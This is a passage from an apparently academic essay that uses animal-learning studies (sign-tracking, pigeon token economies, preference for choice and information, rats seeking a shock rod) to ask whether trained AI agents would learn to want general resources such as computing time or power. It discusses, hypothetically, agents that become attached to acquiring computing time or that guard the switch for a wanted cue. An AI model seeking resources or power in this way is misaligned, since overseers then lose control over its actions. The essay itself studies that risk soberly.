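In these experiments, Y is more like a general resource, because it is present on both successes and failures. X is more like a form that appears only on jobs that would have been rewarded anyway. So rats seem to give a redundant local cue more credit, relative to a shared one, than the rule allows. Jones and Pearce describe a study of people that counts against explaining this just by the fact that sugar followed Y only half the time. Volunteers judged which foods gave an imaginary patient a stomach ache. They rated a redundant food that preceded the ache only some of the time higher than a food common to meals that caused it and meals that didn't. Jones and Pearce suspect that learners pay less attention to a cue that is present whatever the outcome.

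Animals may instead learn about every cue separately and compare them only when they act. An agent that learned this way could have strong local attachments that stay hidden until the resource it wants stops bringing reward. Jones and Pearce tested a theory of this type by giving their rats four sessions in which A was no longer followed by sugar and Y always was. The theory predicted that the rats would then respond more to X, which had earlier been presented with A, and less to B, which had been presented with Y. The rats still responded more to B than to X, and neither response had changed reliably. This counts against hidden attachments, though the retraining may have been too short to reveal them.

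### The food cup between trials

In their rat experiments, Jones and Pearce measured visits to the place where the sugar water arrived, so the results concern what rats expect. The model of Lesaint and colleagues is closer to the question of wanting, because it was built to explain why some rats go to the lever. It doesn't divide one error among the cues. When the simulated rat acts, it attends to a single object, and only that object's value changes. The pull of an action is

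(1 − ω) × planning score + ω × value of the object the action is aimed at,

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on learned values. The planning score is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Suppose the lever is worth 0.8 and the cup 0.3, and going to the lever has a planning score of −0.2 because it is a detour. With ω at 0.5, the lever's pull is 0.30 and the cup's is 0.15, so the rat will usually sign-track. With ω at 0.1, the lever's pull is −0.10 and the cup's is 0.03, so it will usually go to the cup.

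In this model, a lever and a cup that were equally good predictors could both reach a high value without reducing each other's. The lever is worth more only because the rat keeps finding the cup empty between trials. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, simulated this with a learning rate of 0.03, with the cup losing 1% of its value during a short wait or 10% during a long one. In a simplified version, where each pellet moves the cup's value once towards 1, the cup settles at about 0.76 with short waits and 0.24 with long ones. They chose the two percentages by hand to illustrate the effect, so only the direction of the difference means much.

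The rats' behaviour supports this mechanism fairly well. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, rats spent an average of 15.1 seconds of each long wait in the empty cup and 6.8 seconds of each short one. In sessions where they spent longer there, the dopamine burst at the next pellets tended to be larger. Cinotti and colleagues also found that the model predicts the larger burst at the lever after long waits, which it had seemed unable to do. The rat's surroundings also lose value during the wait, so the lever's arrival is a bigger improvement. But the model gets the order of events within a trial wrong. Real rats with short waits tended to visit the cup for about two seconds and then turn to the lever, while simulated rats that could change their choice made more of their cup visits late in the trial.

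Many general resources, such as a bank balance or a computing allowance, are more like the cup than the lever because they are still there between rewards. An agent that keeps checking such a resource will usually get no reward for it, so on this model the resource's value should drop, while a form that appears only just before the reward should keep its value. This is a good argument for scattered attachments, but getting a resource is a brief event, like the lever's appearance, and often comes shortly before a reward. An agent might therefore become attached to acquiring computing time while caring little about the time it already has. Also, the cup loses value only because rats visit it, so a balance that the agent never looks at would keep its value.

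Whether wanting depends on a shared error or on separate ones remains open. Lesaint and colleagues say that real rats almost certainly attend to several features at once, and that their model updates one at a time for simplicity. *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* presents a rival model that splits the prediction of reward into one part for the sign and one for the goal. In its simulated sign-trackers, the sign's part grows large while the goal's stays very small. In its goal-trackers, the goal's part grows while the sign's slowly shrinks. This looks more like how the Rescorla–Wagner rule divides credit. If errors are separate, the ten-to-one advantage of the shared resource disappears, because S and every C can each approach 1.

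### From expecting to wanting

An animal can want two cues to very different degrees even when they have the same predicted value under the rule. Rats, for example, learn that a lever and a tone predict food equally well but are drawn only to the lever. The rule also can't explain why two rats with the same training go to different places. Patitucci and colleagues point out that one could invoke a general difference between the rats, such as sharper senses, but a general difference should affect a rat's behavior on both of its levers. In their experiment, a rat's style on one lever didn't predict its style on the other.

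Prediction and wanting also seem to depend on partly different dopamine receptors. Rats need D1 receptors to learn both goal-tracking and sign-tracking, but *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that only sign-tracking also needed D2 receptors. The paper suggests that D1 receptors serve learning in general and D2 receptors help make a cue attractive.

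Wanting differs from predicting in a way that might favour general resources. Uncertain cues can keep their extra attraction for animals after the uncertainty ends, according to the review by Heck and colleagues. A resource with a p of 0.5 might then attract an agent more than its value of 0.5 warrants. This would require the agent to share the animals' preference for uncertain cues, which prediction errors alone would not produce.

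In many AI agents, the step from prediction to pursuit is more direct. One part of the agent, called the critic, predicts reward, and training strengthens actions that raise the prediction. If the critic has learned the values from the ten-task example, it predicts a reward of 0.09 when the agent faces a familiar task without computing time. Getting computing time raises the prediction to 1, so training strengthens the actions that got it. This effect fades once the agent gets computing time on every such task, because the form then predicts the reward from the start. By then the agent may have a well-established habit of acquiring computing time, but a habit in familiar tasks isn't evidence of a want that would carry over to new ones.

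### What counts as one cue

Every calculation so far assumes that the learner recognizes S as a single thing wherever it appears. That is reasonable for a lever, and Lesaint and colleagues specified which object each of their simulated rat's actions was aimed at. But an agent may get computing time in ways that look quite different, such as filling in a form or renting a server.

If the agent sees the resource as m unrelated things, each appearing in an equal share of the n tasks, then each can gain value in only n ÷ m tasks. Putting that number into the original formula gives each version a value of n ÷ (n + m). With ten tasks and one version, this is 0.91, as before. With five versions it is 0.67. With ten it is 0.5, the same as for the task's own cue, because each version now appears in only one task.

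An agent may recognize both the individual versions and what they have in common. If so, with ten tasks, five versions and equal learning rates, the common feature gets 0.77, each version gets 0.15 and each task's cue gets 0.08. So a learner can become attached to the general resource without ignoring the details, but it needs a feature for "computing time" that is active when the reward comes. A rat may have no such feature for resources in general, though a large network trained on human writing may have one.

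A richer set of features can also work against a general want. Suppose computing time and a job bring a reward of 1 together but none separately. No pair of separate values for the two cues predicts this correctly. With one job and all three situations equally common, the Rescorla–Wagner rule settles on 1/3 for each cue, so it predicts 2/3 when both are present and 1/3 when either is present alone. A learner with a feature for the combination can give that feature a value of 1, leave both separate cues at 0 and make no errors. That agent would value computing time only when it has a job that needs it.

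## Whether animals come to want general means such as tokens, choice and information

A rat in a sign-tracking experiment never gets anything like money, so its attachment to a lever can't show whether it would also come to want something useful in many situations. Other researchers have given animals things closer to general means: tokens they can exchange for either food or water, a choice between ways of getting food, and advance information about a reward.

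If animals learn to want tokens, choice or information for their own sake, the convergent-drive reading has a precedent. But an animal may work for a token only because it can be exchanged for something else, and its desire for information may be innate. An innate desire wouldn't support the comparison with a trained agent, because only learned wants do.

### One token for many needs

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described generalized conditioned reinforcers in 1953. An ordinary conditioned reinforcer gets its effect from one reward, as the rat's lever does from food, but a generalized one gets it from several, usually because the animal can exchange it for any of them. Money is the standard example. Skinner also included other people's attention and approval, which tend to accompany many other rewards.

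Skinner expected these reinforcers to hold their value as an animal's needs change. A token that buys only water is no use to a bird that has just drunk, but if the token also buys food, the bird can use it whenever it is hungry or thirsty. Suppose a bird is hungry half the time and thirsty half the time, independently. A food token is useful 50% of the time and a food-or-water token 75% of the time. A token that met ten such needs would be useful 99.9% of the time.

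This shows how often a token is useful but not how much an animal will want it, which researchers hardly tested for decades. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, mention two attempts from 1966 that produced weak, short-lived effects. They suspect this was because the experiments used a brief signal that was gone by the time the reward arrived, whereas a token stays until the animal spends it.

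In 1936 John Wolfe gave three chimpanzees yellow poker chips that bought water and black ones that bought peanuts. He deprived them of either food or water for 16 hours, switching between the two every two days. They generally chose the chips that bought what they lacked. This suggests that they valued a chip for what it would buy that day. But as DeFulio and colleagues point out, Wolfe had no third chip that bought both, so the experiment couldn't test Skinner's idea.

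### Pigeons with three currencies

DeFulio and colleagues added the third token. Their six pigeons worked in a chamber with a food panel at one end and a water panel at the other. Pecking a key lit a lamp, which served as a token. The bird could later trade its lit lamps one at a time, green for 3 seconds of access to grain, red for a small drink and white for either.

In one experiment the birds had plenty of food at home but had to earn their water. When only the food panel's keys were on, they earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, then usually walked to the other end and spent the white ones on water. White was the sensible choice for a thirsty bird because green tokens couldn't buy water. When the water panel's keys were on, red and white tokens were equally hard to earn and bought the same drink, so a thirsty bird had nothing to gain from choosing white. Four of the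 six birds still tended to prefer it. On average the birds earned 3.65 white tokens for each red one, but the individual ratios ranged from 0.35 to 10.04.

In a second experiment, the birds showed no consistent preference for any colour when every token again required one peck. As the number of pecks required rose, they kept earning white tokens for longer than the others. When the birds were short of food, they stopped earning green and red tokens altogether once each required 25 pecks, but a similar fall in white tokens took as many as 100 pecks per token. This was partly because white tokens were the only way to earn food while the water panel's keys were on.

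Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, tested a much wider range of prices with six new pigeons and tokens on a touchscreen. They first tested each type of token alone and raised its price from 1 peck to as many as 1,500 over successive sessions. They then raised the price within a session, after every reward, until the bird gave up. The averages were:

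| Measure | Food token | Generalized token | Water token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price at which demand began to give way (adjusted scale) | 331 | 215 | 99 |
| Estimated rewards per session at the lowest price | 721 | 1,009 | 91 |
| Last price paid when the price rose within a session | 280 | 207 | 214 |

On the first measure, demand for food tokens held up best as prices rose, followed by generalized tokens and then water tokens. Generalized tokens led only when they were cheapest. That lead is hard to interpret because the birds had to earn both their food and their water while working for generalized tokens, but got one of the two free at home in the other tests. The differences on the last measure weren't statistically significant.

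Tan and Hackenberg then let the birds choose between two types of token at a time. The birds strongly preferred food tokens to generalized ones, and generalized tokens to water ones. They mostly exchanged the generalized tokens for whatever the other type couldn't get them, which was water when the alternative was a food token and food when it was a water token.

So the generalized token ranked in the middle because it stood in for food in one comparison and for water in the other. A bird that wanted general means for their own sake should have ranked it first, since it could be exchanged for everything the food token could. Tan and Hackenberg note that the generalized token required one extra peck, to choose which good to receive, and that pigeons are quick to favour an option that takes less work. But one peck adds little to 150, so any special attraction to the generalized token can't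 have been strong.

*Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons* (Andrade and Hackenberg, 2017) tested something closer to a working economy. Four birds from the DeFulio experiment got all their food and water in daily 90-minute sessions, with both panels on at once. When every token required five pecks, the birds earned about 200 tokens a session. White tokens made up 70% to 100% of the total for three birds, but 89% of the fourth bird's tokens were green or red.

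Andrade and Hackenberg then raised the number of pecks required for everything on the food panel to 50, or 100 for one bird. All four birds, including the one that had avoided white tokens, switched to earning white tokens on the water panel, which required fewer pecks, and mostly exchanged them for food. When the water panel had the higher requirement instead, most did the reverse. Across these changes, the birds kept their intake at 77% of its earlier level, though the peck requirements had risen at least tenfold.

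These pigeons learned to use a general resource well. Their switching doesn't show that they wanted the resource itself, because a bird that cared only about food and water would have switched too. Their preference for white tokens when prices were equal and white had no advantage is better evidence of wanting. Andrade and Hackenberg count five of the six birds in the DeFulio experiment as showing this preference at least some of the time, and three of those five showed it again in the later study. But the later study used the same birds, so it isn't an independent replication, and Andrade and Hackenberg suspect that the birds carried the preference over from the earlier experiment.

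### Pigeons that already have enough

Andrade and Hackenberg tested whether pigeons would keep collecting tokens, as a miser collects money, when food and water were freely available in their home cages. Earning a token still took five pecks, and the birds could still exchange tokens for food and water.

Earnings fell from an average of 236 tokens a session to 44. The three birds that had preferred white tokens still did, and the fourth still preferred green. Well-fed birds may still like to eat a little, so the remaining earnings don't clearly show a want for tokens that outlasts the need for what they buy. The birds earned and spent 93% of these tokens on the food panel, which comes to about two minutes of eating per session.

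Two further tests help show whether the birds wanted the tokens themselves or only the food. In one, the birds could still earn tokens, but trading them in produced only a beep and turned off the lamp. Within a few sessions, all four birds were earning very few tokens. This happened whether or not they had free food at home, so fullness alone doesn't explain it. The result suggests that the birds didn't want tokens for their own sake, as a miser wants money, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A token that no longer leads to food should gradually lose its learned pull, as a shared resource does under the Rescorla–Wagner rule when it appears without reward. Rats work to see a lever that brings no food, but experimenters usually test them only briefly. The pigeons may have wanted the tokens at first and then stopped.

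The other test removed the tokens. Pecking no longer lit any lamps but still led to a chance to eat or drink. If the lamps had been an important part of what the birds were working for, the birds should have worked much less. They kept working at 78% of the previous rate, so the lamps accounted for at most a modest share of their effort.

Andrade and Hackenberg give several reasons for caution about that figure. Other lights still signalled that food was near and may have been enough to keep the birds working. The birds needed only one peck to start trading, so the tokens had little function. They also had free food at home, so anything connected with food was worth less to them than usual.

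They also cite a 1987 result that is more favourable to a general want. David Lubinski and Travis Thompson paired a flashing light with both food and water, and found that the light kept animals performing a task even when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. This is what we would expect if a general reinforcer can outlast particular needs. However, each test lasted only one session of five trials, so the result can't show how long the effect would last.

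A defender of general drives could also argue that two goods are too few to test the idea. The white token could be exchanged for grain and water, while people use money for thousands of purposes over decades. If a shared resource has an advantage because it recurs across many kinds of reward, a pigeon with two kinds is a poor test of what a person, or an agent trained on a thousand tasks, might come to want. This is a fair point, but it means the convergent-drive reading has to rely on evidence from human money, where it is hard to separate what people have learned to want from what they plan to buy.

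### Saving up

Hoarding would be another sign of wanting tokens for their own sake. In the DeFulio experiments, a bird with one token could go on earning more, up to a limit, or peck a second key for the chance to spend what it had. In the first experiment, this took between 1 and 100 pecks. The more pecks it required, the more tokens the birds saved before spending them.

A shopper who lives far from town also buys more on each trip, and doesn't need to like having money to do so. A pigeon doesn't need to reason it out, since it can learn from experience that frequent exchanges are tiring. A bird that enjoyed holding tokens should have saved many even when it needed only one peck to reach the exchange.

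In *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand* (2026), Wan and colleagues tested how five things affected saving in six pigeons: the number of pecks needed to earn a token, the number of pecks needed to open the shop, the number of tokens needed for a helping of food, the number of free tokens, and the size of the payment for a bird's work. Saving changed systematically with both peck requirements and the size of the payment. The price of food in tokens and the number of free tokens had less effect.

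The weak effect of free tokens doesn't quite fit a simple account in which birds save toward a fixed amount of food, because birds given free tokens should then change how much they earn. But it doesn't suggest that the birds like to hoard either. On the whole, their saving followed their costs and wages.

In the DeFulio experiments, birds saved substantially fewer tokens before spending them when the researchers left the lamps off and marked each new token only with a brief tone. This suggests that the lamps mattered, but it doesn't show whether they were rewarding to light or simply helped the birds keep track of how many tokens they had.

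### Coins that an animal won't spend

Animals can become far more attached to tokens than these pigeons were, but the attachment then takes a strange form. Keller and Marian Breland trained thousands of animals for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that was supposed to put coins in a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it.

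When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display. The raccoon rubbed the coins the way raccoons rub the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands call this "miserly", but the raccoon seems to have been handling the coins as if they were food, rather than keeping something that could buy almost anything, as a human miser does.

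The Brelands had similar trouble with pigs, which they trained to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for one reward. The pigs worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months they began dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually took about 10 minutes to move four coins about 6 feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse, although a pig that valued coins as a means to food should have carried them faster.

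The Brelands call this "instinctive drift", meaning that learned behaviour gradually gives way to the species' inherited ways of getting food. Their evidence is trainers' descriptions, with few numbers and no comparison groups, but they saw the drift in one pig after another. They also saw it in chickens that had to peck plastic capsules down a slide. About a fifth of the birds began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor.

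Robert Boakes and colleagues studied the problem under controlled conditions in 1978, with rats that delivered ball bearings in exchange for food or water. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *A study of misbehavior*, the rats were slower to hand over the balls when working for food than for water, and slower with nylon balls than with metal ones. The material of a ball made no difference to the reward. One possible reason the rats were slower with nylon is that it is nicer to chew.

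This behavior looks much more like sign-tracking than like a want for general means. The animal becomes attached to a particular object, and how it treats the object depends on the reward and on how the object feels. The attachment also makes the token less useful, because the animal can't exchange a coin it won't let go of. An AI agent that hoarded keys instead of using them to open chests would have a similar problem.

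The pigeons' lamps were less likely to cause this kind of trouble, since a bird can't carry off a lamp on a wall. That may partly explain why the pigeons used their tokens so sensibly. The comparison is loose, because the species and procedures also differ, but it suggests that the things animals most easily become attached to may not be the ones that work best as money.

Monkeys seem to fall somewhere in between. Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, taught five capuchins to trade three kinds of token for three foods. The monkeys' choices between tokens generally followed their choices between the foods, so they knew what each token bought, but they exaggerated the differences. In 13 of the 25 token sessions, a monkey stuck so firmly to one kind of token in at least one pairing that the researchers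 couldn't work out an exchange rate. In one session, a monkey always chose one Cheerio token over as many as six sunflower seed tokens.

The monkeys may have focused on the favourite token itself and ignored how many of the other kind were on offer. If so, a token can become somewhat attractive in itself, even to an animal that understands its use. Addessi and colleagues can't rule out the simpler explanation that delay made the larger offer less attractive, since the monkeys had to hand over tokens one at a time and got the last of six seeds later than a single Cheerio. Each token could also be exchanged for only one food, so even if the first explanation is right, the monkeys had become attached to something specific.

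### A taste for choice

Pigeons seem to like having several options, even when the extra ones bring no extra food. Having options is closer to having power than a reward cue such as a lit lamp is.

The usual experiment has two stages. A pigeon first pecks at two white keys, each of which occasionally leads to a different second stage. How much it pecks each key shows which second stage it prefers. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, offered one second stage in which either of two lit keys would produce food and another with only one lit key. The pigeons preferred the stage with two lit keys. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, found the same preference in hens, with food available after 20 seconds in either second stage.

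In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden (1980) found that pigeons preferred free choice even when its display was no busier than the forced-choice one. The second stage always had four lit keys. Green keys could produce food, and red keys never did. The free-choice display had three green keys and one red, while the forced-choice display had one green and three red, so the two matched in number of keys, variety of colours and amount of information.

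But the displays still differed in how many keys the birds had learned to connect with food. A pigeon drawn to green keys but with no interest in options would also prefer three of them to one. The same is true of Catania's first experiment, where both lit keys could bring food. So ordinary cue-wanting could explain the preference. If it does, the birds have learned to want specific cues that happen to be more plentiful when they have a choice.

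If the birds did like choice itself, they might have inherited the preference rather than learned it. Another animal may take a wild bird's food, so a bird with two sources is safer than a bird with one, and natural selection could favour birds that prefer places with two. To show that the preference is learned, researchers would need to raise birds with different experiences of choice and see whether their preferences differ.

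In Ono's 2004 study, *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, pigeons practiced with particular combinations of second stages before Ono tested their preferences. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, the pigeons tended to pick whichever side they hadn't seen lately, and this mattered more than whether the side offered a choice. So experience can change the preference, but apparently by making the unfamiliar side attractive, not by teaching the bird that options are valuable.

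The preference for choice also depends on the options. In a 1981 experiment that Behaviorist Book Club describes, pigeons could take a path that ended in a choice between two amounts of food, one of them apparently tiny, or a path that ended in one fixed amount. They almost always took the path without a choice, though the total food was the same either way. If the birds had a general want for options, they should at least have tolerated a poor one, but they worked to avoid it.

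### News that an animal can't use

Information is useful for nearly any goal, and some animals want it even when they can't use it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two monkeys a choice between two coloured targets on a screen. Whichever they looked at, they got either a big or a small drink of water a few seconds later, with equal probability. One colour led to a shape that showed which drink was coming, while the other led to a shape that was unrelated to the size of the drink.

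Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly 100%. The information got them no extra water. It may have helped them prepare to drink, so the researchers ran a second task in which both colours led to an informative shape, one sooner and one later, and both left plenty of time to prepare. The monkeys preferred to get the information sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

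Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. These neurons became more active when a monkey saw the informative colour and less active when it saw the other, much as they do for good and bad news about water. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. So the system that teaches animals to seek water may also teach them to seek information about water.

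But a monkey can want an informative colour without wanting information. Suppose a big drink is worth 1 and a small one 0. The informative colour leads to a shape that predicts either 1 or 0, with equal probability. The other colour always leads to a shape that predicts 0.5 on average. If the monkey values each shape exactly as much as the drink it predicts, both colours are worth 0.5 and the monkey should have no preference.

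Now suppose the pull rises faster than the size of the promised drink, say with its square. The two informative shapes have pulls of 1 and 0, which still average 0.5, but the uninformative shape has a pull of only 0.25. The monkey will choose the informative colour because it likes seeing the shape that promises a big drink, and it loses little by sometimes seeing the other. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say they can't distinguish this explanation from a real dislike of uncertainty using their experiments. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops a related explanation, that animals enjoy looking forward to a reward once they know it is coming.

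Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review this research across species. People, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer to get advance information even when they can't use it. Pigeons and starlings do so even when the informative option brings only a fifth as much food, but rats stop choosing it when they would lose too much food.

The evidence on why animals choose informative options is mixed. Pigeons show no interest in signals that announce only bad outcomes, which suggests they want good news rather than information. Rats, however, will choose the informative option even when no noticeable signal announces a coming reward. Goldfish learned how the task worked but showed no preference for information. Since goldfish also learn to associate signals with food, the researchers took this as a hint that general learning isn't enough to create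 a preference for information, and that some species have evolved a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty.

Ajuwon and colleagues describe another explanation that gives evolution an even larger role. A wild starling that learns there is no food in one place can leave and look elsewhere, so wanting early news helps it find food. On this account, starlings inherit this preference and still act on it in the laboratory, where they have to wait anyway and the news doesn't help.

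The monkeys' switch between colours shows that they learned which colour gave them information, but it doesn't show that they learned to want information. Similarly, a rat has to learn which lever signals food but doesn't have to learn to like food. To find out whether animals learn to value information, researchers would have to follow the preference from early in life, which Ajuwon and colleagues say virtually nobody has done. They suggest starting with cuttlefish, which live for only about two years and so can be tested at every age.

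The convergent-drive reading needs a want that is both general and learned, and until someone does this, neither main explanation establishes one. If the animals want information itself, the want is general, but they may have inherited it. In that case, a trained network would lack it unless its designers rewarded the network for finding things out, as some builders of curious robots do. If the animals want good news, the want is learned, but it is for a particular shape on a screen that signals a big drink of water.

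## Whether a wanted cue can steer flexible pursuit

On the planning reading, even an attachment to a green light can give an agent reason to seek power, but only if the agent plans how to get the light. A moth flies at any lit lamp without planning, so its attraction gives it no reason to seek power. A cue acts as a goal if an animal finds new ways to get it, makes sacrifices for it and pursues it when it is absent.

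### Working for the lever

The best-known evidence that animals find new ways to get a cue comes from the nose-poke test, in which rats work to make a lever appear even though it no longer brings food. Lesaint and colleagues describe how, when Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel ran the test in 2009, both sign-trackers and goal-trackers preferred the hole that made the lever appear, but sign-trackers poked it significantly more.

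A restless rat will poke at anything, so the test includes a second hole that does nothing. Only a preference for the first hole shows that the rat is working for the lever. Practice doesn't easily explain the sign-trackers' lead either, because poking a nose into a hole is much like poking it into a food cup, which the goal-trackers had done more.

King, Tripi and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, ran a similar test on 1,528 rats. The lever again reinforced poking in every group, most strongly in sign-trackers. Sign-tracking scores accounted for 38% of the variation among males, and 48% among females, in how often a rat pressed the lever each time it appeared, but for much less of the variation in poking. King and colleagues treat the presses as the most direct measure of the lever's pull, but the pokes matter more for the planning argument,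 because pressing a lever that is already there isn't a new way of getting it.

Some published scores don't show this difference. *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control* adds a rat's pokes in the working hole to its contacts with the lever, then subtracts its pokes in the useless hole. A rat with 60 useful pokes, 10 contacts and 10 useless pokes scores 60. So does a rat with 20 useful pokes, 50 contacts and 10 useless pokes, though it poked only a third as often to bring out the lever.

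An animal can also pass this test without any foresight. A stored value for the lever, like the one in Lesaint and colleagues' simulated rat, is enough. When a poke happens to bring out the lever, things suddenly look better than expected, and that improvement can strengthen the poke. Suppose the lever starts with a value of 0.8 and the poke with 0. Each time the lever appears, the poke's value moves a tenth of the way toward the lever's, and the lever loses a tenth of its own value because no food follows. After t appearances,

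value of the poke = 0.08 × t × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹.

This peaks at 0.31 after nine or ten appearances and falls to about 0.05 by the fortieth. The simulated rat learned a new way to get the lever, used it for a while and then stopped, without ever representing the lever in advance. It first had to poke the right hole by accident, whereas a planner that knew what the hole did could have poked it from the start.

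### Paying to reach a drug

Addiction researchers often electrify the floor to measure how much pain an animal will tolerate in response to a cue. In *Cue evoked cocaine craving*, rats learned to give themselves cocaine, then had to cross an electrified floor to get it. Association for Psychological Science's *Different Roads, Same Reward* explains that the researchers raised the current daily until the rats gave up. When they brought back a flashing light associated with the cocaine, the rats started seeking the drug again, even though crossing still hurt. Sign-trackers, whom the team had identified by their response to a food cue, were much more likely to cross than goal-trackers. A drug that blocks dopamine in the nucleus accumbens weakened the effect, and amphetamine strengthened it.

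*Fentanyl reinstatement to discriminative cues after conflict in sign- and goal-tracking rats* (Martin, Keefer and Calu, 2022) reports a similar test with 28 rats. The rats had learned that a white light meant fentanyl was available, and had then faced shocks of up to 0.30 milliamps on the part of the floor nearest the drug. After a week's rest, they were tested at half the strongest current each had reached, as in the cocaine study, so crossing was less painful than when they had given up. The light greatly increased their pokes for fentanyl, although none was available. This time, sign-tracking didn't predict which rats would respond most. Only seven of the rats were sign-trackers, and a light that signals when a drug is available may work differently from one that accompanies the drug itself. Still, the link between wanting a food cue and risking pain for a drug doesn't seem to hold for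 every drug and every kind of cue.

These experiments also test something slightly different from what the planning argument depends on. The light increased the rats' motivation to cross the floor, but they crossed it to get cocaine or fentanyl. An advertisement can similarly send someone out in the rain for a pizza without making them want the advertisement. A cue that increases motivation also doesn't necessarily lead an animal to find new ways of getting the reward. In *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, a cue for sugar made rats press harder on the lever that had earned sugar in the past, but not on a second lever that never had.

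There is better evidence that animals will give up food for the cue itself. The pigeons did so when they lost grain by pecking a lit key. *Isolating the incentive salience of reward-associated stimuli* describes rats that preferred a lever to a tone, although both were equally effective signals. Their attraction to the lever led them to make choices that earned significantly less food.

### The shock rod

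*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes the most striking case of an animal enduring electric shocks for a wanted object. The researchers made neurons in rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to laser light delivered through an implanted optical fibre. A metal rod that gave electric shocks stuck out of the chamber wall, and the laser came on whenever a rat was within 2 cm of it.

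Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, often kicking bedding over it. The stimulated rats kept going back. They took an average of five shocks per 20-minute session on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Many chewed the rod, as sign-trackers chew a lever. They flinched at each shock as the controls did, so the stimulation probably hadn't numbed them.

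It also seems unlikely that the rats were putting up with the shocks to get the laser. Only 4 of 19 rats worked hard for the laser when it came without a rod, and those four touched the rod no more than the others. When Warlow and colleagues paired the laser with a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks, the rats took no special interest in that rod, so the shock apparently helped make the original one attractive. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation amplifies whatever strong motivation an object already arouses and, in this setting, turns it into attraction. When a tone signalled a shock that the rats couldn't escape, the same stimulation made them freeze for longer.

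Warlow and colleagues distinguish wanting the thing that hurts from wanting to be hurt. A rat that wanted pain should have thrown itself on the rod, but these rats sniffed at it closely, sometimes held back a paw, and then got too near. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and suggested that the rats were sign-tracking the rod. Their stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, against fewer than two for controls. The rats could have received the laser without a shock by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did.

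Both teams also hid the rod behind an opaque block that the rats had to climb. In the first study, all five stimulated rats climbed over, about five times each in 15 minutes, while the five controls each crossed at most once. This is closer to pursuing a goal than anything the rats did in the lever trials, because they couldn't easily see the rod, the block was new to them, and the laser was off until they got near the rod again.

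The climbing is a little less impressive in light of the later study, where control rats also crossed the barrier about seven times a session, though usually without touching the rod. Stimulated rats crossed about 13 times and usually did touch it. So some climbing is ordinary exploration, and the groups differed more clearly in whether the rats touched the rod after crossing. Nguyen and Berridge had also put a scent under the rod in the main experiment. If it was there during the barrier test too, the rats may have been able to locate the rod by smell when they couldn't see it.

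The attraction depended heavily on the laser. When Warlow and colleagues switched it off, every rat still touched the rod at least once, but seven of the eight made less than half as many touches as the day before. In the later study, contacts fell to about 22% of their earlier level in one group of rats and below 15% in another, and rose again when the laser was switched back on. The first touch suggests that the rats had learned something that could bring them to the rod without stimulation, but its effect didn't last through many shocks. An agent that stopped pursuing a green light after one bad session would have little reason to secure the light's electricity supply.

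Ordinary training did not produce these rats' attachment to the shock rod, so the attachment is poor evidence about what agents will come to want. It is better evidence about how narrow and arbitrary a strong want can be. Using the same method, Warlow and colleagues made some rats choose sugar over cocaine and others cocaine over sugar, each about 87% of the time, depending only on which reward they paired with the laser.

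### Wanting and cognitive desire

Suppose you decide at breakfast to visit a bakery that afternoon because you remember how good its bread is. Later, on the way to a meeting, you smell a different bakery and find yourself in the queue. Kent Berridge treats these as two kinds of desire. The first is cognitive desire, in which you represent an outcome (the bread), believe it will be good, and have some idea of how to get it. The second is "wanting", which a cue can trigger without any such belief.

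Haight and Flagel (2014), in *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, make a similar distinction, noting that the lever's pull on a sign-tracker isn't the kind of value that guides actions toward their outcomes. That pull can persist after the reward loses its value. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had learned to dislike their sugar water went to the cup less but didn't lose interest in the lever, though other experiments have produced conflicting results.

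The planning argument relies on something like the cognitive kind of wanting. An agent that guards the switch for its green light has to represent the light while it is off, expect that guarding the switch will keep the light available, and count that as a reason to act now. An attraction that begins when the light comes on isn't enough by itself to produce this behavior. The salt-starved rats ran to a lever they had once avoided when it appeared. This shows that "wanting" can change without new experience of the reward, but not that the rats would have gone looking for the lever.

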